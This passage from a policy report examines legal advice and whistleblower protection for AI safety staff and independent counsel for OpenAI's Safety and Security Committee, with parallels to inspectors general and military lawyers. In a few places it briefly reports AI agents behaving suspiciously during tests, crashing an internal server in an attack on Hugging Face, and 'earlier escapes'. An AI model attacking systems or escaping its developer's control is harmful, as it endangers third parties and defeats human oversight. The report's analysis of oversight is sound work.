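
But she may have to prove that she qualifies for the immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken its documents and given them to his lawyer. He invoked the immunity and asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the claim. The court refused because it could not yet tell what he had taken or whether he meant to use it only to investigate a possible violation of law. An AI researcher who copies a whole project folder in case she needs it would face the same difficulty. OpenAI's policy also treats taking documents outside its IT system as theft unless the law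 protects doing so. She would do better to list the relevant documents and where they are stored, and let her lawyer decide which ones to ask for.

The immunity in § 1833(b) requires a suspected violation of law, which excludes much of what worries safety staff. Suppose a researcher believes that a new model design will make dangerous behaviour impossible to detect. Building it may be legal, in which case § 1833(b) probably does not protect her if she shows the design to her lawyer, however serious the danger. The signatories of the 2024 open letter similarly complained that whistleblower laws in general did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

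The immunity also does not stop an employer from dismissing someone. It covers only liability under trade-secret law, so OpenAI could still try to sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement. A court might well refuse to enforce the agreement against an employee who had only asked a lawyer about a suspected crime, but it would have less reason to refuse if the employee had described a secret design that was lawful.

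In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose information while getting legal advice, and it covers dangers to health and safety as well as breaches of law. A researcher in London could therefore tell her lawyer about a dangerous but lawful model with more confidence than a colleague in San Francisco.

### California's protection for safety staff

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, partly fills the gap left by laws that protect only reports of illegality. It bars developers of the most powerful AI models from retaliating against a covered employee who reports, with reasonable cause for her belief, a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Reports of such a danger are protected even if the company has broken no law.

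The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control or helping someone make a biological weapon. The risk of a model encouraging individual users to harm themselves would probably not qualify.

Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most members of a safety team should qualify, but a product engineer who discovers the same danger may not, which makes little sense if the engineer is the only person who saw it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the bill wanted.

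An employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her superiors or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Outside evaluators are not on the list, so Korbak's conversations with METR would probably not count as protected reports, although his warnings to OpenAI's management might. If he sued, he would have to show that a protected report contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons.

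That standard is demanding for an employer, and it matters because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI dismissed her for that reason or for her objection, and an employee who had to prove the company's motive by herself would usually fail.

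Private lawyers are not on SB 53's list of recipients either. If a researcher suspects that OpenAI has broken SB 53, federal law lets her show trade secrets to her lawyer in confidence. That protection may not apply if she sees a catastrophic danger but no breach, even though SB 53 would protect her if she reported the same evidence to the Attorney General. She might then be unable to show her lawyer the evidence safely when she wants help writing the report. This is an inference from the wording of the two statutes, and no court appears to have considered it. She could still describe the danger to her lawyer without the secret details and disclose those only to the state.

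SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. The company must send the employee who made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. In its policy, OpenAI promises employees who report anonymously only that Compliance will follow up and tell them when the review has ended. OpenAI may send monthly updates in practice, but an employee who relied only on the policy would not know to expect them. She also might not know that directors should hear of her report even if Compliance decided not to escalate it.

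### The EU directive and the bill in Congress

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is the only one of these laws that deals directly with access to advice. Article 20 requires member states to ensure that people who report breaches of EU law can get comprehensive and independent information and advice. The advice must be free and easily accessible to the public, and it must cover the available procedures, remedies and protection against retaliation. In the Netherlands, for example, a public body called the House for Whistleblowers gives this advice. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act itself.

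The directive provides for free advice on how to report, but it requires legal aid only in some criminal and cross-border civil cases and otherwise leaves legal assistance largely to national law. An adviser might tell a researcher in Dublin which authority to contact, but lack the time and expertise to work out whether a model evaluation breached the AI Act. OpenAI's policy has an appendix for EU staff that cites the directive and explains when they may go to the press, but it doesn't mention the free advice, which they may need before using any of the other rights.

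US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies across the country. This group is much broader than SB 53's definition of a covered employee. The bill would cover reports of breaches of federal law, security lapses that might let foreign entities steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, even if that failure broke no other law.

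In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, so staff should not rely on it. Even if it passes, they would need to find and pay a lawyer to enforce it.

### Free legal help and its limits

Some help is free. Whistleblower Aid, a US nonprofit, represents whistleblowers at no charge and acted for Frances Haugen in her dispute with Meta. Koch, one of the writers on the bill in Congress, founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helps people inside AI companies find legal and other support. In Britain, the charity Protect runs a free, confidential advice line for workers. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group that campaigns for Grassley's bill, helps people find a lawyer, who may charge a fee.

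A private lawyer may also work without advance payment if the case could bring in money later. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of large penalties, and SB 53 lets employees who win a retaliation case recover their legal fees. Neither helps much when a researcher needs to know whether she may send a file to METR tomorrow. She has suffered no retaliation yet and no regulator is likely to impose a penalty, so a lawyer who depends on a future award has little reason to advise her.

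Nonprofits have to choose their cases too. They mainly help people who have decided to report something or are close to doing so, while many safety staff just want to know whether an ordinary part of their job could get them into trouble. A company could pay an outside employment law firm to give any employee who asks a few hours of advice, on terms that prevent the firm from telling the company who called or why. This would cost little compared with an AI researcher's salary, and employees could use it before a dispute began. They might reasonably distrust a firm that hoped for more work from their employer, so the company would have to choose one that did no other work for it.

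A personal lawyer, however good, advises one employee rather than the safety team, and two members of the team may need different lawyers. If one researcher approved a test and another says the test was inadequate, helping the second could harm the first. The three dismissed researchers wrote a joint letter, but OpenAI gave them different reasons for dismissing them. A lawyer asked to represent all three would have had to consider whether one might defend himself by blaming another.

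Personal counsel also has no authority over the team's work. A personal lawyer could tell Korbak what he risked by messaging Greenblatt on Signal, but she could not approve the channel, interpret OpenAI's contract with METR for the rest of the team or insist that the company give METR more logs. If the rules were unclear, her safest advice would probably have been to stop talking to Greenblatt until OpenAI gave written permission. That might have saved his job, but it could have slowed the investigation he was there to help.

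## Does OpenAI's safety committee have its own lawyers?

The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed wrote to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can stop the company from releasing a model, something no lawyer they might have hired could have done. But if the committee tries to use this power and the company objects, the committee will need advice on its rights. OpenAI accepted two agreements in 2025 that describe those rights. Neither appears to guarantee the committee its own lawyer, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have said publicly whether the committee has one.

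### A nonprofit and a company with nearly the same directors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company, appoints its directors and can remove them. Both organisations share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

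The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change because they supervise nonprofits in their states. Each agreed not to object in return for promises about how OpenAI would govern itself. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded the promises in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October with the nonprofit. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises its main conditions.

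OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the nonprofit's board. Under the California memorandum, it oversees the company's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. The nonprofit and the company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

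Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC in September 2026. His appointment satisfied, about six weeks early, a condition that a second director serve only the nonprofit, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*.

When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On most other matters they may consider profits. A director who sits on both boards must therefore keep track of which organisation he is acting for and what kind of decision he is making.

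### What the agreements provide

The California memorandum contains no clause entitling the SSC or the nonprofit's board to separate counsel, and Delaware's conditions don't seem to contain one either. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that includes lawyers from the advocacy groups Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reviewed both agreements point by point and listed no such right in either.

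Paragraph 13 of the memorandum comes closest to giving the SSC its own lawyers. The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the services and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to research, models and the company's employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit board's view prevails. The SSC could argue that a lawyer is one of these resources, but the full nonprofit board would decide, and most of its members are also directors of the company that would pay. The company might also offer one of its in-house lawyers, since the paragraph covers access to employees.

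The nonprofit could hire a law firm itself. Its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, and in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. So the SSC could have separate counsel despite the missing clause, but it may need the approval of a board with divided loyalties.

The committee may already have authority to hire advisers, as boards often grant their committees that power. The nonprofit's board defined the committee's powers in a written resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. The contract containing the approval right and the agreement on services and resources are not public either.

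The memorandum provides the directors with lawyers only for training. Under paragraph 21, directors who sit on both boards must attend annual training on their duties to each, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside counsel who know corporate and nonprofit law. This could help a director notice when he is about to treat a safety decision as a commercial one, but it doesn't replace advice on whether the committee can block a particular upcoming release. The compliance officer is also an officer of the company, and the memorandum doesn't specify who hires the outside lawyers. Kolter and Christiano don't have to attend, because each sits on only one board.

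The attorneys general arranged better access to outside advice for themselves than for the SSC. Delaware's attorney general hired independent counsel and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the restructuring. Paragraph 20 of the memorandum allows California's attorney general to hire experts to review certain future transactions, such as a change of control, and to charge the nonprofit for them. The memorandum gives the SSC no equivalent right, although the SSC may have to judge a model's risks far more often than California has to review a change of control.

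Renny Hwang, deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, one of the group's operating companies, signed the memorandum for the nonprofit. A lawyer from the business therefore signed an agreement meant to preserve the nonprofit's control over the business. Groups of companies often share lawyers for such tasks, and the signature does not show who advised the nonprofit's directors during the negotiations. They may have had an outside firm. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, so it probably had no full-time lawyer on its own staff.

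### Why the company's lawyers have a conflict

The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, which is a separate corporation from the company, whereas a safety team and a product team are parts of the same client. The SSC's approval right comes from a contract between the nonprofit and the company. If the two disagree about what the contract allows, a lawyer who advised both would be advising opposite sides of a dispute, which Rule 1.7 treats as a conflict. This is an inference from the general rule, but the case for separate counsel is considerably stronger for the SSC than for a safety team inside the company.

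The attack on Hugging Face shows how such a dispute could arise. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a test on 27 June 2026, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. It is unclear whether anyone told the SSC. If Kolter had heard about the crash and wanted the tests to stay off, such a dispute could have followed.

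The company's lawyers could have argued that the committee may only halt "the release of models or AI systems", and that nobody was releasing anything. A lawyer for the committee could have replied that the committee oversees both the development and deployment of models, and that halting a release is only the most severe example of the measures it can require. The second reading seems better to me on the wording alone, but the unpublished contract might settle the point either way. The committee would have needed an answer within hours from someone with no reason to prefer the narrower reading.

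OpenAI might object that the company's lawyers have no such reason, since its directors must also put the mission first on safety questions. That would be a good answer if everyone agreed on what counts as a safety question, but OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". A lawyer who decides that a military contract, for instance, is an ordinary commercial matter is also deciding that the directors can consider profits and that the SSC may have no say.

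A lawyer for the nonprofit as a whole would have a milder version of the same problem. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) notes that the nonprofit will receive additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed and could bias the SSC's decisions about releases. The target is distant, so the effect on any single decision may be small. Still, the nonprofit's board has a large investment to protect, and the SSC would be safer with a lawyer who took instructions from the committee alone.

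Separate counsel would also affect who can read the SSC's legal advice. A director can normally see the legal advice given to the corporation he serves, so Altman, as a director of the nonprofit, might be able to read what its lawyers told the SSC about a dispute with his company. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), a Delaware court explained that a board can openly form a special committee, which may then hire its own lawyers and keep its communications with them from a director who is not on the committee. The case concerned an ordinary business corporation, though, and the SSC might not qualify as such a committee. The SSC would have a much weaker claim to confidentiality if it shared the company's lawyers.

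When OpenAI announced the SSC's new form in September 2024, the committee included Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. She could probably spot a weak legal argument from the company. But a director votes on the committee's decisions and does not act as its lawyer, and privilege might not cover her comments to colleagues. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he hoped to offer the committee expertise, but his field is AI safety rather than law.

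### The request for disclosure

In September 2026 the coalition Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own counsel. It wanted the answer in the company's first annual report on progress towards its mission, as part of an account of how directors who sit on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards manage their divided loyalties. It also asked what staff and money the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has. The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help oversee the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants.

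The company promised California that it would publish such reports at least annually. It had not published one when the coalition wrote, and none appears to be public as of early December 2026, more than a year after the restructuring. The memorandum does not set a date for the first report, but a gap this long is hard to reconcile with a promise to publish annually.

The coalition's question is also slightly too broad to settle the matter. OpenAI could answer that the nonprofit's board has retained a law firm, but that firm might work mainly on grants and taxes, or take instructions from directors who also run the company. It would be more useful for OpenAI to disclose who can instruct the lawyers in a safety dispute and whether the SSC can hire a different firm without asking the board.

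California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack makes it more urgent to know whether the SSC has its own lawyers. The state sued both the nonprofit and the company and wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two could share a defence if they agree about what happened. But one law firm could not easily represent both if the nonprofit argued that the company failed to tell the SSC about earlier escapes and the company answered that the SSC asked too few questions.

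It is unclear who represents either defendant. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He did not distinguish between the nonprofit and the company. The SSC also has its own reason to want separate advice, because OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation of the attack, and lawyers defending the company have an interest in its findings.

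### What Kolter said about delays

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed a model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what the company sends it. It also suggests that the SSC doesn't need a lawyer every time it wants a delay, because if the company accepts a request, nobody has to work out whether the contract required it to.

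But two successful requests are weak evidence of what would happen if the company refused one. In the reported testimony, Kolter gave no dates or reasons for the delays, so they may have been short and inexpensive for the company. They may also have come before the restructuring, since the committee predates the current contract. He testified roughly two months before the Hugging Face attack, and as a director of an organisation that Musk was suing, he had some reason to describe the oversight as working well. The testimony doesn't show who advised the committee on either occasion. A committee unsure of its powers might also have asked only for delays it expected the company to accept.

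A lawyer might help most often with Kolter's many requests for data. If the company said it could not share an incident report because its lawyers had marked it privileged, the SSC would need someone to check that claim. The memorandum entitles Kolter to safety information shared with the company's board, but the clause might not cover a report that never reached that board.

### Audit committees and the White House accord

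US law already gives one kind of board committee the right to its own lawyers. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, covers the audit committee, which oversees a listed company's accounts and outside auditor. Committee members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. The committee may hire independent counsel and other advisers whenever it decides it needs them, and the company must provide the funding the committee considers appropriate.

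The rule on funding is as important as the right to hire. Without it, a chief executive who disliked the committee's questions could let the committee choose any lawyer and then refuse to pay. The law does not require audit committees to use separate counsel for everything, and they can still choose a firm that the general counsel recommended, but they do not need management's permission to hire a lawyer when management is the problem.

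OpenAI's SSC has no such right under section 301, because the section covers audit committees of listed companies and OpenAI is not yet listed. Its chief financial officer told staff in August 2026 that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. Section 301 would then apply to the committee that oversees the company's accounts, but not to the SSC, which belongs to the nonprofit and oversees model safety. OpenAI would have to pay for lawyers to help directors examine its revenue figures, but would have no similar duty if directors wanted to examine a dangerous model.

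OpenAI could fix this without new legislation. The nonprofit and the company could amend their contract to let the SSC hire lawyers and technical experts on its own authority and require the company to pay them. The attorneys general could also ask for the amendment, but they have less leverage than they had in 2025 because they have already agreed not to object to the restructuring.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and five other technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is unclear whether the accord allows the board committees to hire their own lawyers. Because the accord is voluntary, a committee whose company refused to pay for a lawyer could not rely on it in court.

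### How staff would reach the committee's lawyer

If the SSC hired a lawyer, the client would be the nonprofit, acting through the committee, while the safety team works for the company. A researcher who called the lawyer would be talking to counsel for a different corporation, so privilege would be less certain to cover the call than it was in *Upjohn*, where employees spoke to their own employer's lawyers. Courts often let a parent and its subsidiary share privileged information, but they may be less willing when the two are in dispute. Paragraph 13 gives the nonprofit access to the company's employees, which should help a researcher who answers the committee's questions more than one who contacts the lawyer on her own initiative.

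There is no public sign that a researcher at OpenAI can take a question directly to a lawyer working for the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, the Compliance team decides whether a safety concern goes to the SSC, and the committee would then have to decide whether to pass it to a lawyer. Because of these two steps, a researcher who asked whether she could stop a test would probably not get an answer until the test had finished.

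Section 301 offers a partial model. It requires audit committees to set up a procedure for employees to raise concerns about accounting confidentially and anonymously. The SSC could do the same for safety concerns, and have its lawyer read the messages before anyone in the company does. However, section 301 doesn't require anyone to advise the employee who raised the concern, and safety staff often need an answer.

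The committee could let its lawyer answer some of the safety researchers' questions directly. For example, a researcher might ask whether a retrained model needs a full set of safety tests before release. The lawyer could interpret the policy and take the answer to Kolter, and the committee could then tell the company to run the tests. A lawyer hired by the safety team could give the same interpretation, but the product team could ignore it. The main advantage of giving the committee separate counsel is that it can order the company to follow the advice, though it has to be willing to do so.

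If the researcher asked whether she could lose her job for contacting the committee, the committee's lawyer would still have to refer her to a lawyer of her own.

The SSC could also get too many questions. Its members are part-time directors, and they can't rule on every disagreement about a test. If every question went to the committee, its lawyer would soon have a backlog, and managers might tell staff to wait for an answer. The SSC would probably need at least one full-time employee to sort the questions, send routine ones back to the company's lawyers and call Kolter about the few urgent ones.

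## US inspectors general and military lawyers: separate advice required by law

Congress has gone further for inspectors general, who audit and investigate US government agencies from the inside, than it did for audit committees. Since 2008, the law has required each one to get legal advice from lawyers outside the control of the agency's general counsel. Congress also forbids Defense Department officials from interfering with the advice of judge advocates, the military's uniformed lawyers.

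Both groups have disagreed with an organisation's chief lawyer on serious questions, though neither closely resembles an AI safety team. The best-documented case is the argument in 2002 and 2003 over how harshly US interrogators could treat prisoners at Guantánamo Bay.

### Inspectors general and agency lawyers

Congress set up a network of inspectors general in 1978 to find fraud and waste. They report to the head of the agency and to Congress, and with few exceptions the agency head may not stop their investigations. At first, most of the inspectors general appointed by the president got their legal advice from the agency's general counsel, who also advises the agency head and states the agency's legal position. An inspector general who suspected that a programme was breaking the law might have had to consult the office that had advised the programme.

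The fullest evidence on how this worked is in *Inspectors General* (1995), a survey of 27 presidentially appointed inspectors general by GAO, the auditing agency that works for Congress. Some of their lawyers had previously worked in a general counsel's office and told GAO they had felt pressure there to conform to senior officials' views. At one agency, the general counsel's office had once instructed the inspector general's lawyer in writing not to advise on a particular issue.

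The 1978 law let inspectors general hire their own lawyers. The share with lawyers in their own office rose from 33% in 1985 to 58% in 1990 and 81% (22 of 27) in 1994. GAO interviewed officials at seven of these offices. Four had moved their lawyers into their own office after specific bad experiences with the agency's general counsel. At the Interior Department, the agency's chief lawyer had asked for the move.

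This is good evidence that people in the job thought it mattered whom their lawyers worked for, but much weaker evidence that the legal advice improved, because GAO did not read any of that advice. GAO reported that its comparison gave no sign that lawyers in a general counsel's office were less able to advise independently, but it compared the number of lawyers, their grades and their duties, which reveal little about whether a lawyer would contradict her boss.

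The inspectors general reported few disagreements between their lawyers and agency lawyers in the previous two years, and staff usually settled those. Several said the real disputes were with programme officials, about the facts or how the law applied to those facts. OpenAI's investigators had a similar dispute with managers over whether a user was dangerous enough to report.

### Lawyers on loan from the general counsel

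Five of the inspectors general in GAO's survey still used the general counsel's lawyers. Three of them, at the Defense Department, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services, had signed written agreements with the general counsel and were satisfied. The details varied, but the agreements had four main terms:

- The general counsel sets up a separate division whose lawyers advise only the inspector general.
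- The inspector general has a say in choosing and appraising these lawyers. The general counsel needs the inspector general's consent to transfer or dismiss them, or to give them other duties.
- The inspector general can tell the lawyers to keep a sensitive matter from the rest of the general counsel's office.
- The lawyers may help the inspector general even when he disagrees with the general counsel's legal opinion.

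The restriction on sharing sensitive matters resembles screening, in which an office bars some of its lawyers from a matter and its files so that others can handle it.

An AI company could copy most of this without hiring a separate firm. It could assign one of its lawyers to the safety team, let the head of safety help choose her and evaluate her performance, and promise in writing that she may disagree with the general counsel. She would still represent the company, so the company would still control attorney-client privilege. She also might have to tell the general counsel some of what she learns, since a company lawyer who discovers a serious violation may have to report it to someone more senior. GAO was writing about government departments, so its findings can only suggest that this would work in a company.

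The Federal Emergency Management Agency signed a similar agreement in 1984 but never put it into practice. A decade later, the inspector general's main legal adviser was a mid-ranking lawyer with many other duties. Her performance plan classed her work for him as "noncritical", which gave her a reason to answer his questions last.

The inspectors general with working agreements could also end them. They told GAO that they would hire their own lawyers if they began to doubt the advice, which gave the general counsel a reason to keep his promises. A safety team unhappy with its assigned lawyer would probably have to ask management for a different one.

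### The 2008 law

By 2008 most presidentially appointed inspectors general had their own lawyers, but many at smaller agencies did not. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, sent a questionnaire to all 64 inspectors general and received 49 replies. POGO's *Inspectors General* argued that a general counsel's job is to protect the agency, which conflicts with an inspector general's role. The general counsel could also weaken an investigation by deciding what to remove from a report or whether to refer a case for prosecution.

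Government Executive's *Report says inspectors general lack independence, resources* (2008) describes a general counsel who insisted that an inspector general remove information from a public report. The inspector general disagreed but felt compelled to comply. Meta's researchers described much the same experience with their slides on teen safety.

Government Executive also reported that the Defense Department's inspector general was by then the only presidentially appointed one without separate counsel. The other two offices whose inspectors general had been satisfied with their agreements in 1995 had evidently hired their own lawyers since, perhaps because those inspectors general became dissatisfied or because their successors preferred separate counsel.

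The U.S. Congress, in the *Inspector General Reform Act of 2008*, made separate advice compulsory. An inspector general whom the president appoints must get legal advice from a counsel who reports to him or to another inspector general. At the smaller agencies, an inspector general has three options:

- appoint a counsel who reports to the inspector general
- pay to use a counsel who works for another inspector general
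- pay to use staff of the council to which all inspectors general belong

The last two options matter because many offices are tiny. Thirteen of the offices that answered POGO had six or fewer staff, and might not have enough work for a lawyer. Small AI companies could also share a lawyer for their safety teams, but they compete with each other and would worry more about their secrets than government agencies do.

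The requirement doesn't seem to have been expensive. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Inspector General Reform Act of 2007* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that separate counsel and several other new powers would cost $53 million over five years. The inspectors general had budgets of almost $2 billion in 2006 alone.

President George W. Bush signed the bill but objected to one possible reading of it. In *Statement on Signing the Inspector General Reform Act of 2008*, Bush (2008) argued that each agency needs a way to reach a single, final determination of what the law is. Congress had included a clause preserving the duties of agency counsel, and he took it to mean that the agency's chief legal officer and its head would still make that determination.

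Four senators who had sponsored the bill replied two weeks later. They agreed that the law left the general counsel's authority intact, but they wanted an inspector general who disagreed with the general counsel to be free to record the disagreement in reports to the agency head and Congress (Office of Senator Grassley, *Senators protest presidential signing statement on Inspector General Reform Act*, 2008).

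The two positions are compatible, because an agency can follow its general counsel's interpretation while the inspector general tells Congress that the interpretation is wrong. The same division would suit an AI company. The general counsel could keep the final say on the company's legal position, and the safety team's lawyer could send a written disagreement to the board.

A later dispute at the Justice Department showed why this right to disagree matters. The FBI had begun withholding some wiretap, grand jury and credit records from the department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz. He argued that the 1978 law entitled him to all of them. In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch authoritative legal opinions, concluded that the department could withhold some of the material. Horowitz took his case to Congress, which passed a law in 2016 that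 strengthened access to records for inspectors general.

Horowitz's lawyers could not overrule the department's, but he could take his argument to Congress, which could change the law. A safety team would need a comparable body to appeal to, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

### Who was the military's chief lawyer?

The Army, Navy and Air Force each have two senior lawyers. The president appoints the general counsel, a civilian who usually comes from outside the service. The judge advocate general is a career officer who leads the uniformed lawyers. The Defense Department also has a general counsel, who is by statute its chief legal officer. For years the civilian and uniformed lawyers disagreed about which of them had final authority on legal questions within each service.

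In 1992 the Defense Department tried to put the judge advocates general under the civilian general counsels. It backed down after senators objected while considering David Addington's nomination as the department's general counsel. The Air Force made a similar attempt in May 2003, when its secretary, James Roche, issued an order that made his general counsel, Mary Walker, the service's chief legal officer and gave her authority over the uniformed lawyers.

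The civilian lawyers reasonably argued that a service secretary, as a civilian who answers to the president, needs one lawyer to be responsible for the advice he receives. The uniformed lawyers replied that they knew military law and operations better, and that an officer with a long career in the service could give unwelcome advice more easily than a political appointee. By the time of Roche's order, the two sides had already argued over interrogation, where the consequences were much more serious.

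### The first interrogation decision

In October 2002 the commander at Guantánamo Bay asked for permission to use harsher methods on prisoners, including stress positions, 20-hour interrogations, removing their clothes, frightening them with dogs, and using a wet towel to make them think they were suffocating. His legal adviser, Lieutenant Colonel Diane Beaver, a judge advocate, concluded that the methods were lawful but recommended further legal and medical review of the more severe ones before anyone used them.

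The staff of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, asked the military services for comments. In early November, the services identified serious legal concerns and called for more analysis, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008). The Air Force doubted that many of the methods were legal.

Jane Dalton, the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then began a broader review. She later said that the chairman, General Richard Myers, told her to stop it because William Haynes, the Defense Department's general counsel, wanted it stopped. Neither man remembered this. The Senate Armed Services Committee found her version convincing enough to put the words "Joint Staff Review Quashed" in the heading of its account.

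On 27 November Haynes, the lawyer advising Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld, sent him a one-page memo recommending most of the methods. The services had submitted their objections in writing and on time, but Haynes did not mention them. Rumsfeld approved the recommendation on 2 December.

Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, heard about abuse at Guantánamo later that month from the Navy's criminal investigators. He complained to Haynes in person, but nothing changed. On 15 January 2003 he gave Haynes an unsigned memo that described most of the harsher methods as at least cruel and unusual treatment and at worst torture. Mora later wrote that he had threatened to sign the memo that afternoon unless he heard that the methods were being suspended. Rumsfeld suspended them the same day.

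Mora, who got the methods suspended, was a civilian political appointee, while Beaver, who had first approved them, was a judge advocate. Beaver's independence from the general counsel did not make her advice better. Mora succeeded because he could speak directly to Haynes and because a signed memo would have been hard to ignore if it became public.

### The judge advocates' objections in 2003

Rumsfeld had Haynes set up a working group to recommend which methods to allow, and Walker led it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel supplied the legal analysis, which the group had to treat as authoritative. John Yoo, a lawyer in that office, set out its position in a memo dated 14 March 2003. He argued that federal laws against assault and torture did not apply when the president, as commander in chief, authorised the interrogation of enemy combatants. He also argued that a prosecuted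 interrogator could claim necessity or self-defence.

In February and March, senior uniformed lawyers from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps objected in writing. Jack Rives, the Air Force's deputy judge advocate general, warned that some of the harshest methods would be crimes under US military law, and that interrogators and their commanders could face prosecution at home or abroad. Thomas Romig, the Army's judge advocate general, doubted that courts would accept the Justice Department's theory. The judge advocates also feared that enemies would treat captured Americans the same way, and that the armed forces would lose the public's respect.

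Kevin Sandkuhler, the senior lawyer for the Marine Corps commandant, pointed out that the Office of Legal Counsel did not represent the services. He thought this explained why its opinion showed no concern for service members. His point is the strongest argument for separate advice in the episode. Rumsfeld needed to hear from Yoo about the extent of the president's power and from the judge advocates about the risk that a soldier might later face a court martial.

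A similar gap could arise at an AI company. If an executive asks the general counsel whether the company may release a model, the general counsel might give a sound answer but overlook the position of the researcher who has to sign the safety report. A lawyer who worked with the safety team every day would be more likely to notice the omission.

The working group finished its report on 4 April. The report included some of the risks the judge advocates had raised but kept the legal analysis they disputed. On 16 April Rumsfeld approved 24 of the report's 35 methods for use at Guantánamo. He allowed isolation but not removing prisoners' clothes or frightening them with dogs.

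It is unclear whether the judge advocates influenced that choice. They had sent their memos to Walker as head of the working group, and there is no clear public evidence that Rumsfeld read them. Rumsfeld may have become more cautious because of Mora's protest in January or advice from his senior officers. Although Mora had helped bring about the working group, he later wrote that he did not know it had issued a final report.

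### What happened afterwards

In 2003 several military lawyers looked for help outside the government. They visited Scott Horton, who led the New York City Bar Association's committee on international human rights, and asked him to challenge the interrogation policy.

The Justice Department itself abandoned Yoo's memo in December 2003, when Jack Goldsmith, the new head of its Office of Legal Counsel, told the Defense Department to stop relying on it. Photographs of US soldiers abusing prisoners at Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison became public in April 2004. In 2005 Senator Lindsey Graham, a military lawyer in the Air Force Reserve, put the judge advocates' memos in the Congressional Record, and Congress restricted Defense Department interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the minimum protections of the Geneva Conventions,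 which include a ban on cruel treatment, applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda.

Bush had nominated Haynes to a federal appeals court, but the Senate never confirmed him. Beaver, Dalton, Mora and Haynes all appeared at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 17 June 2008, published as *The Origins of Aggressive Interrogation Techniques* (2008). The committee's chairman, Levin (2009), said in *Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* that the committee had condemned in its final report both the policy and senior officials who had tried to shift the blame for abuse onto low-ranking soldiers.

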